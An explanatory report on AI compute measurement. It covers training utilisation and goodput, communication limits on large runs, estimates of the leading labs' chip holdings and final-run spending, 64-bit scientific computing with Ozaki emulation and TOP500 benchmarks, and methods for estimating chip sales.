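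Pedersen and colleagues measure something close to hardware utilisation from counters on the chip. They multiply the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. On an H100 that multiplied large matrices continuously, the clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, while the published peak is based on 1,830. That chip could have reached only 74% of peak even if its tensor cores had been busy in every cycle.

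MFU is usually measured only while training is running. Engineers account for lost time with goodput, which in training means the share of total time spent on steps that end up in the final model. (Inference benchmarks use the word differently.) *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) calculates the chip capacity a run consumes by dividing its model FLOP by MFU × goodput.

Much of the lost time comes from breakdowns. Meta logged 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024. It had planned 47 of them, and faults in GPUs and their memory caused more than half of the rest. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the restarts.

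Reflection lost more in training Beam, whose main training stage lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, with 103 restarts and a goodput of 77%. Of the roughly 5 days not spent on productive training, other uses of the cluster took 1.7, which leaves about 3.3 days lost to the restarts, or an average of 47 minutes each. The median time from a failure to the next training step was only 9.7 minutes, so much of the loss presumably came from a few long outages and from repeating work done since the last saved copy of the model. After several fixes, goodput rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

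Goodput also leaves out the warm-up after each restart, when Beam's chips took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal MFU. This warm-up lowered the average MFU from 21% to 18%. Multiplying 18% by the goodput gives about 14% for the whole period, and dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the chips' peak output over 21.9 days gives 13%. Applying the steady 21% to all 21.9 days would overestimate the training compute by nearly two-thirds.

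Breakdowns become a bigger problem as runs grow. Beam had one restart for every 1,200 chip-days, and Llama 3.1 had one interruption for every 1,900. At those rates, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every 17 to 27 minutes, less time than Beam's chips needed to return to full speed. A run of that size therefore needs more reliable hardware or a way to keep training while some of its chips are down.

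### Utilisation in published runs

| Run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 Google TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| 608 jobs at Nvidia, 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100s each | 25% on average |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% steady, 18% on average |

The common assumption that large runs reach about 40% MFU comes from the first two rows. But companies are more likely to publish an MFU they are proud of, so Pedersen and colleagues' average of 25% may be more typical of everyday training. In a separate review of several large clusters at Nvidia, training averaged about 20% over two weeks, while the reviewers considered 35–50% healthy. Only a fifth of the workloads had a reported MFU.

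Some low utilisation figures have simple causes. One robotics job on 256 H100s ran slowly because someone had left a debugging option on, and removing it raised utilisation 2.5-fold. But Beam's utilisation was 21% even after considerable optimisation. Reflection had, for instance, shortened each training step by 10% by replacing a small program that left too few of the chip's processing blocks free for communication.

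A mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently than a dense model. Beam has 256 experts, so each one processes only a small part of the tokens and the matrix multiplications are smaller. The chips also have to send tokens to wherever the right experts are stored. In later stages with longer texts, Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% and then 7.7%. Part of that fall probably comes from Reflection's formula, which leaves out attention. Attention accounted for only about 2% of the operations in the main stage, but its share grows with text length.

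### Why faster chips can lower MFU

Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, and the chip could do the arithmetic in 40 milliseconds at peak speed. The MFU is then 40%. A new chip with twice the peak speed could do the arithmetic in 20 milliseconds. If everything else takes as long as before, the step takes 80 milliseconds. Training is 25% faster, but the MFU has dropped to 25%.

Something like this seems to have happened between Llama 3.1 and Beam. Each of Llama's chips delivered about 405 trillion useful operations per second, or 41% of an H100's peak. Each of Beam's chips had a peak 2.3 times as high but ran at 21% of it, delivering about 470 trillion. The comparison is rough because the two models are so different, but a forecaster who assumed 40% of the new chip's peak would have expected almost twice what Reflection got.

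Lower-precision training also gains less speed than the chips' peak rates imply. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a small language model was only about 20% faster with 4-bit arithmetic than with 16-bit, although Nvidia's chips are at least four times as fast in 4-bit work. Only some of the matrix multiplications used 4-bit numbers, and the stored weights stayed at 16 or 32 bits. In *Quartet II* (2026), a 1.1-billion-weight model trained 1.85 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit on a single gaming card. About 60% of the 4-bit run's time went to operations that the method doesn't speed up, so even infinitely fast 4-bit arithmetic could not have made training much more than three times as fast as in 16-bit.

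When a run mixes formats, the peak speed has to be a mixture too. Pedersen and colleagues calculate it as

effective peak = total operations / sum of (operations in each format / peak speed in that format)

If a chip can do 10,000 trillion 4-bit or 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a run uses each format for half its operations, the effective peak is 4,000 trillion. Pedersen and colleagues followed one run on 6,144 GB200s that normally mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. When its engineers switched to 16-bit alone to look for errors, the speed stayed about the same, but the reported MFU rose because the peak in the denominator was lower.

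### How communication limits very large runs

A larger run needs more chips to finish in the same time, and engineers have four main ways to divide the work. They can give groups of chips different texts and combine the resulting weight changes, split each matrix among several chips, put different layers on different chips, or put different experts on different chips. All four require the chips to exchange data.

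Splitting by layers also leaves chips idle, because later layers can't start until earlier ones have finished. With P stages and a batch cut into m portions, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time, which is 20% for four stages and 12 portions. More sophisticated schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time but use more memory.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) works out how large a training run can get before data movement becomes a serious constraint. A chip's share of a matrix multiplication can be pictured as a three-dimensional block, with the arithmetic proportional to its volume and the data moved proportional to its surface area. If eight times as many chips share the same multiplication, each side of the block halves. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter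 of the data, which is twice as much data per operation.

Larger models have larger matrices, which makes the work easier to divide among chips, but the layers still have to run one after another, as do the updates to the weights. Developers can make fewer updates by using more tokens for each one (a larger batch), but beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens hardly improve the update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this critical batch size grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute.

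They then simulated three-month runs, searching for the best way to divide each one. Their threshold is the size at which MFU falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain:

| Chip | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixtures of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

Communication becomes the bottleneck at lower thresholds on the H100 than on the A100, because an eight-chip H100 server has 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of an A100 server but only about twice the memory and network bandwidth.

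Above the threshold, extra chips still speed up training, but each adds less. Delays that extra bandwidth can't remove set a hard limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the minimum time for one matrix multiplication, including communication, at 9 microseconds. A model with 100 blocks of two layers each needs 400 sequential multiplications per update, which take at least 3.6 milliseconds. That allows about 2.2 billion updates in three months, or nearly 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 4 million tokens per update. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the largest model that could be trained in that time has about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per weight per token.

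These numbers are very uncertain because the limits depend on the square of the ratio between batch size and number of layers. If batches could grow as fast as researchers at DeepSeek have reported, the dense threshold for the H100 would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. If instead all the chips were linked as fast as those inside one server, it would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are a partial step toward this. But the simulation ignores breakdowns, which would make very large runs harder than in the simulation.

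Communication is unlikely to be the first limit developers hit. At 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take about 6.4 million H100s, several times what any lab had at the end of 2025.

### The size of the largest runs

A company that trains one model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days, with 40% utilisation over the whole period, gets

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

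That much compute is enough to train a dense model with 1.7 trillion weights on 34 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. At Beam's overall utilization of 13%, the same chips would deliver only 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six), doubling roughly every five months. The tensor cores of Nvidia's best chips sped up by only 43% a year, so most of the growth came from using more chips for longer.

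OpenAI researchers estimated that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, based on about 15 models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 models and estimated a doubling time of about six months. Where possible, Epoch AI counted the operations from a model's design. Otherwise it estimated them from the chips used, the training time and an assumed utilisation, often 10%. If actual utilisation was 40%, an estimate that assumed 10% was four times too low, but an error that stays the same over the years does not affect the growth rate.

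The fivefold trend is less certain for the last two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the leading closed models is limited after early 2025. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Grok 4 still holds the record for known training compute, but it is hard to know whether this is because nobody has trained a larger model or because the labs haven't published enough to tell. Secrecy seems the likelier reason, given how much the labs' computing capacity has grown.

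Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, makes the compute used in newer runs harder to estimate. Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, more than twice the chip-days of the main training stage. Around four-fifths of those chips generated the model's attempts at tasks, and generating text uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume an MFU of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If the MFU for reinforcement learning is between 1% and 20%, Beam's total training compute could be between 4 × 10²⁴ and 15 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

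### How much compute the leading labs use

Most of the world's AI chips don't work for the labs that train the best-known models. Epoch AI estimated how much each of five labs used for research, training and inference in December 2025, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
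| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI converts this power into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rents Nvidia chips in the same mix that Nvidia sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier. It counts about 1,450 watts for each H100 and 2,090 for each GB200, including the surrounding equipment, and treats a GB200 as 2.53 H100s. The interval comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The simulation includes a 10% chance that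 the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other site power.

As a check, Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion would rent at market rates, and got 1.64 million. The estimates from spending and power agree less well for 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000 H100-equivalents respectively.

The other labs' compute is harder to estimate. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a leaked OpenAI memo. Google and Meta own their chips, but they also use them for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many to customers. The intervals are wide because Epoch AI partly had to guess how much compute is left for the AI labs.

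The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the labs used 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the leading labs use less than half is therefore probable but not certain. The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

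The labs' share has probably risen since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of newly sold chips is growing about 2.5-fold.

### The share that goes to a final training run

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. Research compute covers much more than the run that produces a released model, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

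Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research compute spending went to final training runs. OpenAI's 2024 figures came from press reports, while the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs when they went public. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's estimated FLOP by the speed of an H800 at an MFU of 15–35% (lower for reinforcement learning), then multiplied the resulting GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

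| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's spending figure excludes chips it owns, so its true share may be a little lower.

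These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, since experiments keep chips less busy than a carefully prepared final run does. If final runs take 10% of spending and run at an MFU of 35%, while everything else runs at an MFU of 15%, final runs account for about 21% of FLOP.

If OpenAI used half of its compute for research and a tenth of that for final runs, it would have had about 87,000 H100-equivalents for final runs at the end of 2025, close to the 100,000 chips in the example above. Using its whole fleet for one 100-day run at 40% utilisation would have given it about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twelve times the estimate for Grok 4. No lab would stop serving its customers to do this, but a lab can train a much bigger model without buying or renting more chips if it gives one run a larger share of the chips it has.

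## Compute for scientific simulation

Simulations of weather, fluids and materials divide their subject into cells or atoms and calculate how these change over many short time steps. Rounding errors can build up over those steps. For example, if a program adds 0.00001 kelvin per step to a temperature of 300 kelvin, the temperature should rise by 10 kelvin after a million steps. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 300 are about 0.00003 apart, so every sum rounds back to 300 and the temperature never rises. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 500 million times closer together, so the program gets the right answer with them.

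A careful programmer can avoid this error, for instance by storing the change separately. FP64 is attractive because most programmers who use it never have to think about the error. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026), a survey by about 40 numerical scientists, compares this safety margin to the error correction built into computer memory. Some simulations work with less precision. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for example, has run its main forecasts mostly in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021.

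FP64 also takes up a lot of silicon. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits of precision. FP64 has 53 and FP16 has 11, so an FP64 multiplier is about 23 times as large. AI models don't need the extra precision, so a chip maker that sells mainly to AI companies has little reason to include FP64 hardware.

### The rise and fall of 64-bit speed

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip of each year grew 41.2% a year, compared with 68.7% for 16-bit speed. In the trends they fitted to the full set of datacenter GPUs, 64-bit speed doubled every 2.05 years for chips with more than eight ordinary 64-bit units per processing block, and every 3.79 years for the rest.

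These trends don't show the sharp fall in Nvidia's 64-bit speed since 2022. It peaked that year with the H100, at 67 trillion FLOP/s on tensor cores, then dropped to about 37 trillion with the B200 in 2024 and only about 1.3 trillion with the B300 in 2025. The B300 has so few 64-bit units that it falls outside the faster group, so it doesn't lower that group's growth rate. Extrapolating 40% annual growth from the H100 would have given about 184 trillion FLOP/s in 2025, about 140 times what the B300 offers.

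AMD kept its 64-bit units longer. Its MI355X, also from 2025, reaches 78.6 trillion FLOP/s, which gives AMD a 63-fold lead over Nvidia in Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison. That lead may not last, because Nvidia's Rubin is back up to 33 trillion, while AMD's newer AI chip, the MI455X, reaches only 5 trillion. AMD plans a separate chip with much more 64-bit hardware, the MI430X, for 2027.

### How supercomputers are ranked

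The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Solving for n unknowns takes about (2/3)n³ operations on a table of n² numbers. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, so a machine can come close to its peak speed.

Many simulations do far less arithmetic per byte. In a fluid simulation, each cell interacts only with its neighbours, so nearly all matrix entries are zero and programs store only the nonzero ones. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves a problem of this kind, and memory bandwidth limits its speed. A third benchmark, HPL-MxP, solves a dense system like HPL's but allows low-precision arithmetic for most of the work, provided the final answer has 64-bit accuracy.

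TOP500 (2026) gives these scores for the two fastest machines, in petaflop/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s):

| Benchmark | El Capitan (United States) | LineShine (China) |
|---|---|---|
| HPL | 1,809 | 2,198 |
| HPCG | 17.4 | 22.0 |
| HPL-MxP | 16,700 | 7,920 |

El Capitan is 960 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPCG, a memory-limited benchmark. Whether it outranks LineShine also depends on the benchmark, because El Capitan has AMD accelerators with matrix units and LineShine has only ordinary processors. Japan's Fugaku, which led the HPL ranking in 2020, now has a quarter of El Capitan's HPL speed but 92% of its HPCG speed. Six years of progress in accelerators have therefore sped up memory-limited work much less than HPL.

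The HPL scores of all 500 systems on the TOP500 list added up to 2.43 exaflop/s (2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) in November 2020, according to TOP500 (2020). *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports a total of 19.57 exaflop/s for November 2026. The total therefore grew 42% a year, doubling every two years, but it rose only 4.4% in the six months to November 2026. Only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever, and the top ten did not change, according to TOP500 (2026). One six-month period is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because the five fastest machines make up 38% of the total and a single new machine can raise it by a tenth. The speed needed to enter the list has grown more slowly than the total, by about 14% a year since 2020.

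The list's organisers believe that new hardware is going into AI clusters instead. Owners choose whether to run HPL and submit a score, and The Next Platform (2025) warns that the list by no means covers the whole high-performance computing market. The TOP500 therefore tracks public scientific machines better than it tracks the world's computing capacity, which has grown much faster.

### Solving in low precision and correcting in 64 bits

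HPL-MxP relies on a method called iterative refinement, which many scientific programs can also use:

1. Factorise the matrix in low precision, which means writing it as a product of two triangular matrices. This takes nearly all the operations.
2. Use the factors to find an approximate solution.
3. Put that solution back into the original equations in 64-bit arithmetic and calculate how far off it is.
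4. Use the same factors to find a correction, add it to the solution, and repeat from step 3 until the error is small enough.

Each correction multiplies the error by roughly κu, where u is the rounding error of the low-precision format (about 0.0005 for FP16) and κ is the matrix's condition number, which measures how strongly small errors in the input affect the answer. If κ is 100, each correction cuts the error 20-fold, and about a dozen give 16 correct digits. For a million unknowns, the factorisation takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations and the dozen corrections only about 5 × 10¹³, so the 64-bit work adds almost no computation. The basic method fails to converge in FP16 once κ exceeds about 2,000, though more elaborate versions can handle matrices with higher κ.

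In June 2026, the HPL-MxP score was 9.2 times the HPL score for El Capitan and 11.5 times for Aurora, both American machines, and 3.6 times for LineShine. SoftBank's CHIE-4 had the largest ratio, at 24.4 times. Every machine's HPL-MxP score is calculated from the number of operations the ordinary 64-bit method would need, so these ratios are close to real savings in time. But the benchmark's test matrix is well suited to refinement, and the speedup would be smaller or absent for a real problem with a high condition number.

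### Emulating 64-bit multiplication

The Ozaki scheme goes further and builds 64-bit matrix products entirely out of low-precision ones. This is worthwhile because low-precision arithmetic has become so much faster than 64-bit arithmetic. According to *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026), 8-bit arithmetic is 30 times as fast as 64-bit on Nvidia's GH200, whose GPU is from the same generation as the H100, and 120 times as fast on the B200. The ratio is about 3,500 on the B300.

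The original version cuts each number into seven or eight slices of a few digits each and multiplies the slices with one another, which can take 36 matrix multiplications. The newer version, Ozaki II, multiplies remainders instead. For example, 17 × 23 can be computed by dividing both numbers by 7, 9 and 11 and keeping the remainders, which are 3, 8 and 6 for 17 and 2, 5 and 1 for 23. None of these remainders is above 8, and multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 6, 4 and 6. By the Chinese remainder theorem, only one whole number below 7 × 9 × 11 = 693 leaves those remainders, and it is 391, the product of 17 and 23.

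To multiply two matrices, the program first scales every row of one and every column of the other so that the entries become whole numbers. It then takes the entries' remainders for 15 or 16 divisors of up to about 255, multiplies the matrices of remainders for each divisor in 8-bit arithmetic, and reconstructs the result. This limits the speedup to about a sixteenth of the ratio between 8-bit and 64-bit speed, or sevenfold on the B200.

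In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured the scheme on three chips. The table shows native speed followed by emulated speed for square matrices, in trillions of 64-bit FLOP/s. Emulation uses 8-bit floating-point numbers on the GB300 and 8-bit integers on the other two chips.

| Matrix side | AMD MI355X | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia GB300 |
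|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 → 7 | 27 → 8 | 1.1 → 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 66 → 66 | 35 → 74 | 1.1 → 31 |
| 16,384 | 69 → 124 | 36 → 131 | 1.1 → 64 |
| 32,768 | 66 → 134 | 36 → 127 | 1.1 → 74 |

Emulation slows down multiplications of small matrices on the MI355X and B200, because converting the numbers takes longer than multiplying them. On large matrices, it doubles the MI355X's speed and more than triples the B200's. The GB300's gain is 67-fold, mainly because the chip's native speed is so low. With emulation, it reaches 74 trillion FLOP/s, only slightly above the peak of the H100 from 2022.

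Matsuoka (2026), who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, argues for emulation in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* and calculates higher ceilings of 135 trillion FLOP/s for the B300 and 473 trillion for Rubin. The measured GB300 speed is 55% of his B300 ceiling, and Nvidia lists 200 trillion for emulation on Rubin, 42% of his ceiling for that chip, so forecasters would do well to halve such ceilings.

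Świrydowicz and colleagues also found that, with enough divisors, the emulated products stayed close to the native ones even for matrices with condition numbers up to 10¹⁷. The emulated products were identical to the last bit on all three chips, whereas native results differed slightly from chip to chip.

The scheme failed a different test, in which the group multiplied each column of the first matrix by a random power of two and divided the matching row of the second by the same power. This scaling leaves the exact product unchanged, and native 64-bit results did not change either. The emulated results lost accuracy even with fairly small powers and were clearly wrong from about 2³⁴. In the emulation, all the numbers in a row share one scale, so when a row contains both huge and tiny values, the tiny ones lose most of their digits. A simulation that mixes quantities of very different sizes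 in one matrix could have this problem, although its programmers could often rescale the data first.

Emulation also needs memory to store the remainders. Two 40,960-by-40,960 matrices and their product take up 37.5 gigabytes, and the 16-divisor version raises the total to about 120 gigabytes. The program ran out of memory on the B200 with matrices of that size.

### Simulations without large matrix multiplications

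The main objection to emulation is that most simulations spend little time on dense matrix multiplication. Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled 11 scientific programs and benchmarks, including codes for heat flow, fluids, molecules and nuclear reactors. Dense multiplication dominated only one of them, the HPL benchmark. They conclude that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing.

Everyone who wrote the paper works for AMD, which plans to sell the MI430X to people who want native FP64. They counted programs without weighting them by the computer time each uses, and their sample contains no program that calculates the behaviour of electrons in materials, a large field that relies heavily on dense matrices. The true share could well be higher than 10%, but the objection is sound for weather and fluids.

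Supporters of AI chips reply that memory bandwidth limits these programs anyway, so slow arithmetic does no harm. That was true while chips had plenty of 64-bit units. Many fluid and weather codes use stencils, which update each cell from its own value and those of its neighbours. Matsuoka's example, a stencil with seven points, performs about 0.5 operations per byte. The roofline model then gives these ceilings:

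| Chip | 8-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Native 64-bit peak, ordinary units (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Stencil ceiling (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 34 | 3.35 | 1.7 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 37 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 1.3 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 33 | 22 | 11 |

The B300 has more than twice the H100's bandwidth but runs the stencil more slowly, because its 64-bit units can't process data as fast as its memory supplies it. AMD's MI455X would have the same problem: its 64-bit units would limit it to 5 trillion FLOP/s, while its bandwidth would allow nearly 12 trillion. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 core routines on AMD hardware and estimate that arithmetic would become the bottleneck for about 50 of them on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

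Matsuoka agrees that native B300 units are too slow for stencils, but argues that emulation can help here too. If a program converts the numbers inside the chip just before using them, memory traffic stays the same and the stencil can run at full memory speed. This result is a calculation that measurements have yet to confirm. Nvidia engineers who reviewed an earlier version pointed out that it omitted the work of splitting each input into remainders. With that work included, Matsuoka finds that multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector is faster on the native units for now. He also estimates that a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many simulations use, would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300 for a grid of 1,024 points per side, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory were the only limit.

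Simulations also divide, take square roots and evaluate functions such as logarithms. Agullo and colleagues list these among the open problems for emulation, along with handling infinities and invalid results. They expect ready-made replacements to work for dense multiplication but to be unattractive for most sparse operations. *You Only Convert Twice* (2026) extends the scheme to chains of products and cites versions that run on 4-bit tensor cores, the units whose speed has grown most in recent chips.

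### Learned models

Scientists can also avoid high precision by training a neural network to imitate a slow part of a simulation. They train the network on the results of accurate simulations or on measurements, then run it as ordinary AI inference in 16 bits or fewer. If it replaces a part that took 80% of the running time, the whole program can run at most five times as fast, however fast the network is.

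Much larger gains are possible when a network replaces the time steps. ECMWF put a learned weather model, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025. The centre reported that AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. But each AIFS forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere that the physics-based system produces, and AIFS was trained on decades of past weather reconstructed with a physics-based model. Most fields have no comparable training data.

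A network can also fail without warning on conditions unlike its training data, so Świrydowicz and colleagues favour keeping a conventional solver to correct its output. As in iterative refinement, a fast method produces an answer and a slower one checks it, but the check requires some of the 64-bit work that the network would otherwise avoid.

### Converting an AI-compute forecast

Forecasts of AI compute usually count H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. The same number can mean very different amounts of simulation, depending on which chips are behind it. For 10 million H100-equivalents, the speeds above give:

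| If all the chips were | Number of chips | Large dense 64-bit multiplication (exaflop/s) | Seven-point stencil (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 million | 670, native | 17 |
| B300 | 4.4 million | 5.7 native, about 325 emulated | 5.7 |
| Rubin | 1.1 million | 37 native, about 226 emulated | 12 |

These figures are upper limits or single-chip speeds, and they exclude the time chips spend exchanging data. Even so, moving from H100s to B300s with no change in AI compute would cut native 64-bit speed more than 100-fold. Emulation would recover about half of the original speed, but only on large dense matrices. Google's TPUs and other AI chips without 64-bit units would add nothing to the native figures.

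A forecast that AI compute will grow tenfold therefore implies close to tenfold growth only for learned models and for solvers that can do nearly all their work in low precision. For stencils and sparse matrices, a better starting point is the number of chips multiplied by the memory bandwidth of each. Bandwidth per chip has grown 23% to 30% a year. This estimate works only if the chips have enough 64-bit units to keep up with their memory. The seven-point stencil needs at least 0.5 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s for every terabyte per second of bandwidth, and the B300 has about a third of that.

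## Counting chips sold and data centers built

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate their number in two ways, both of which Epoch AI uses. One is to work out how many chips the makers must have sold to earn the revenue they report. The other is to find the data centers that house the chips and estimate how many each one holds.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips and servers every quarter under the heading "Compute". This revenue was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the year after. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data converts revenue into chips roughly as follows:

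units of a chip = compute revenue × hardware share × that chip's share / average price

Hardware accounts for 95–99% of the revenue, and software and cloud services make up the rest. Estimates of each chip's share of revenue come mostly from Nvidia's statements to investors, and prices come from press reports and analysts. If Nvidia earned $28 billion from hardware in one quarter of 2024, with 80% of it from H100s and the closely related H200s at an average price of $28,200, it would have sold about 794,000 of these chips. Epoch AI considers any average price between $25,000 and $32,000 plausible for that year, which would put sales between 700,000 and 896,000.

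A Monte Carlo simulation varies all these inputs at once and produces a range of sales estimates. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates sales of 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000.

Price is the hardest input to estimate. Nvidia sells some GPUs alone and others in complete servers, where part of the price covers other components. Estimates of the price of a 72-GPU GB200 rack range from $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and Nvidia reports some of that separately as networking revenue.

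Jensen Huang provided a rare check on Epoch AI's estimates when he disclosed that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China up to October 2025. (He said 6 million Blackwells because he was counting dies, and each GPU has two.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The upper ends of its quarterly intervals for Blackwell add up to only 2.97 million, so those intervals are probably too narrow. The overestimate for Hopper partly offsets the underestimate for Blackwell, and Huang's total in H100-equivalents is about 8% above the model's.

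The close match between Epoch AI's Hopper estimate and Nvidia's disclosed total is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a bug fix in January 2026 pushed the estimate above Nvidia's total, and Epoch AI then brought it back down by slightly raising its assumed prices.

Google doesn't sell its TPUs through a division with its own accounts, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in its 2024 fiscal year, and custom accelerators made up roughly 65–70% of that. Subtracting about $1 billion from Meta leaves $7–7.5 billion for TPUs. Epoch AI then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

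price = production cost / (1 − profit margin)

A seventh-generation TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Analysts' estimates of the price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

The mix of chips can matter more than their number. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when each TPU generation entered production. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated combined computing power by 36%, because it counted more of them as newer models.

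For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei accounts for only about 3% of the computing power sold recently, so even a fourfold error would hardly change the world total.

### What the conversion to H100-equivalents does

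Epoch AI weights each chip by its dense 8-bit speed, but other measures would give different weights. For Nvidia's B300, the specifications give:

| Basis of comparison | B300 | H100 | H100s per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 4,500 | 1,979 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8 | 3.35 | 2.4 |
| B300's 4-bit speed against H100's 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 14,000 | 1,979 | 7.1 |

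The last comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic for the H100 and 4-bit for the B300, because the H100 has no 4-bit hardware. It applies to a developer who runs a model in 8-bit on H100s and would switch to 4-bit on B300s, if arithmetic speed is the bottleneck in both cases. For a developer who would stay with 8-bit, it overstates the gain by a factor of three.

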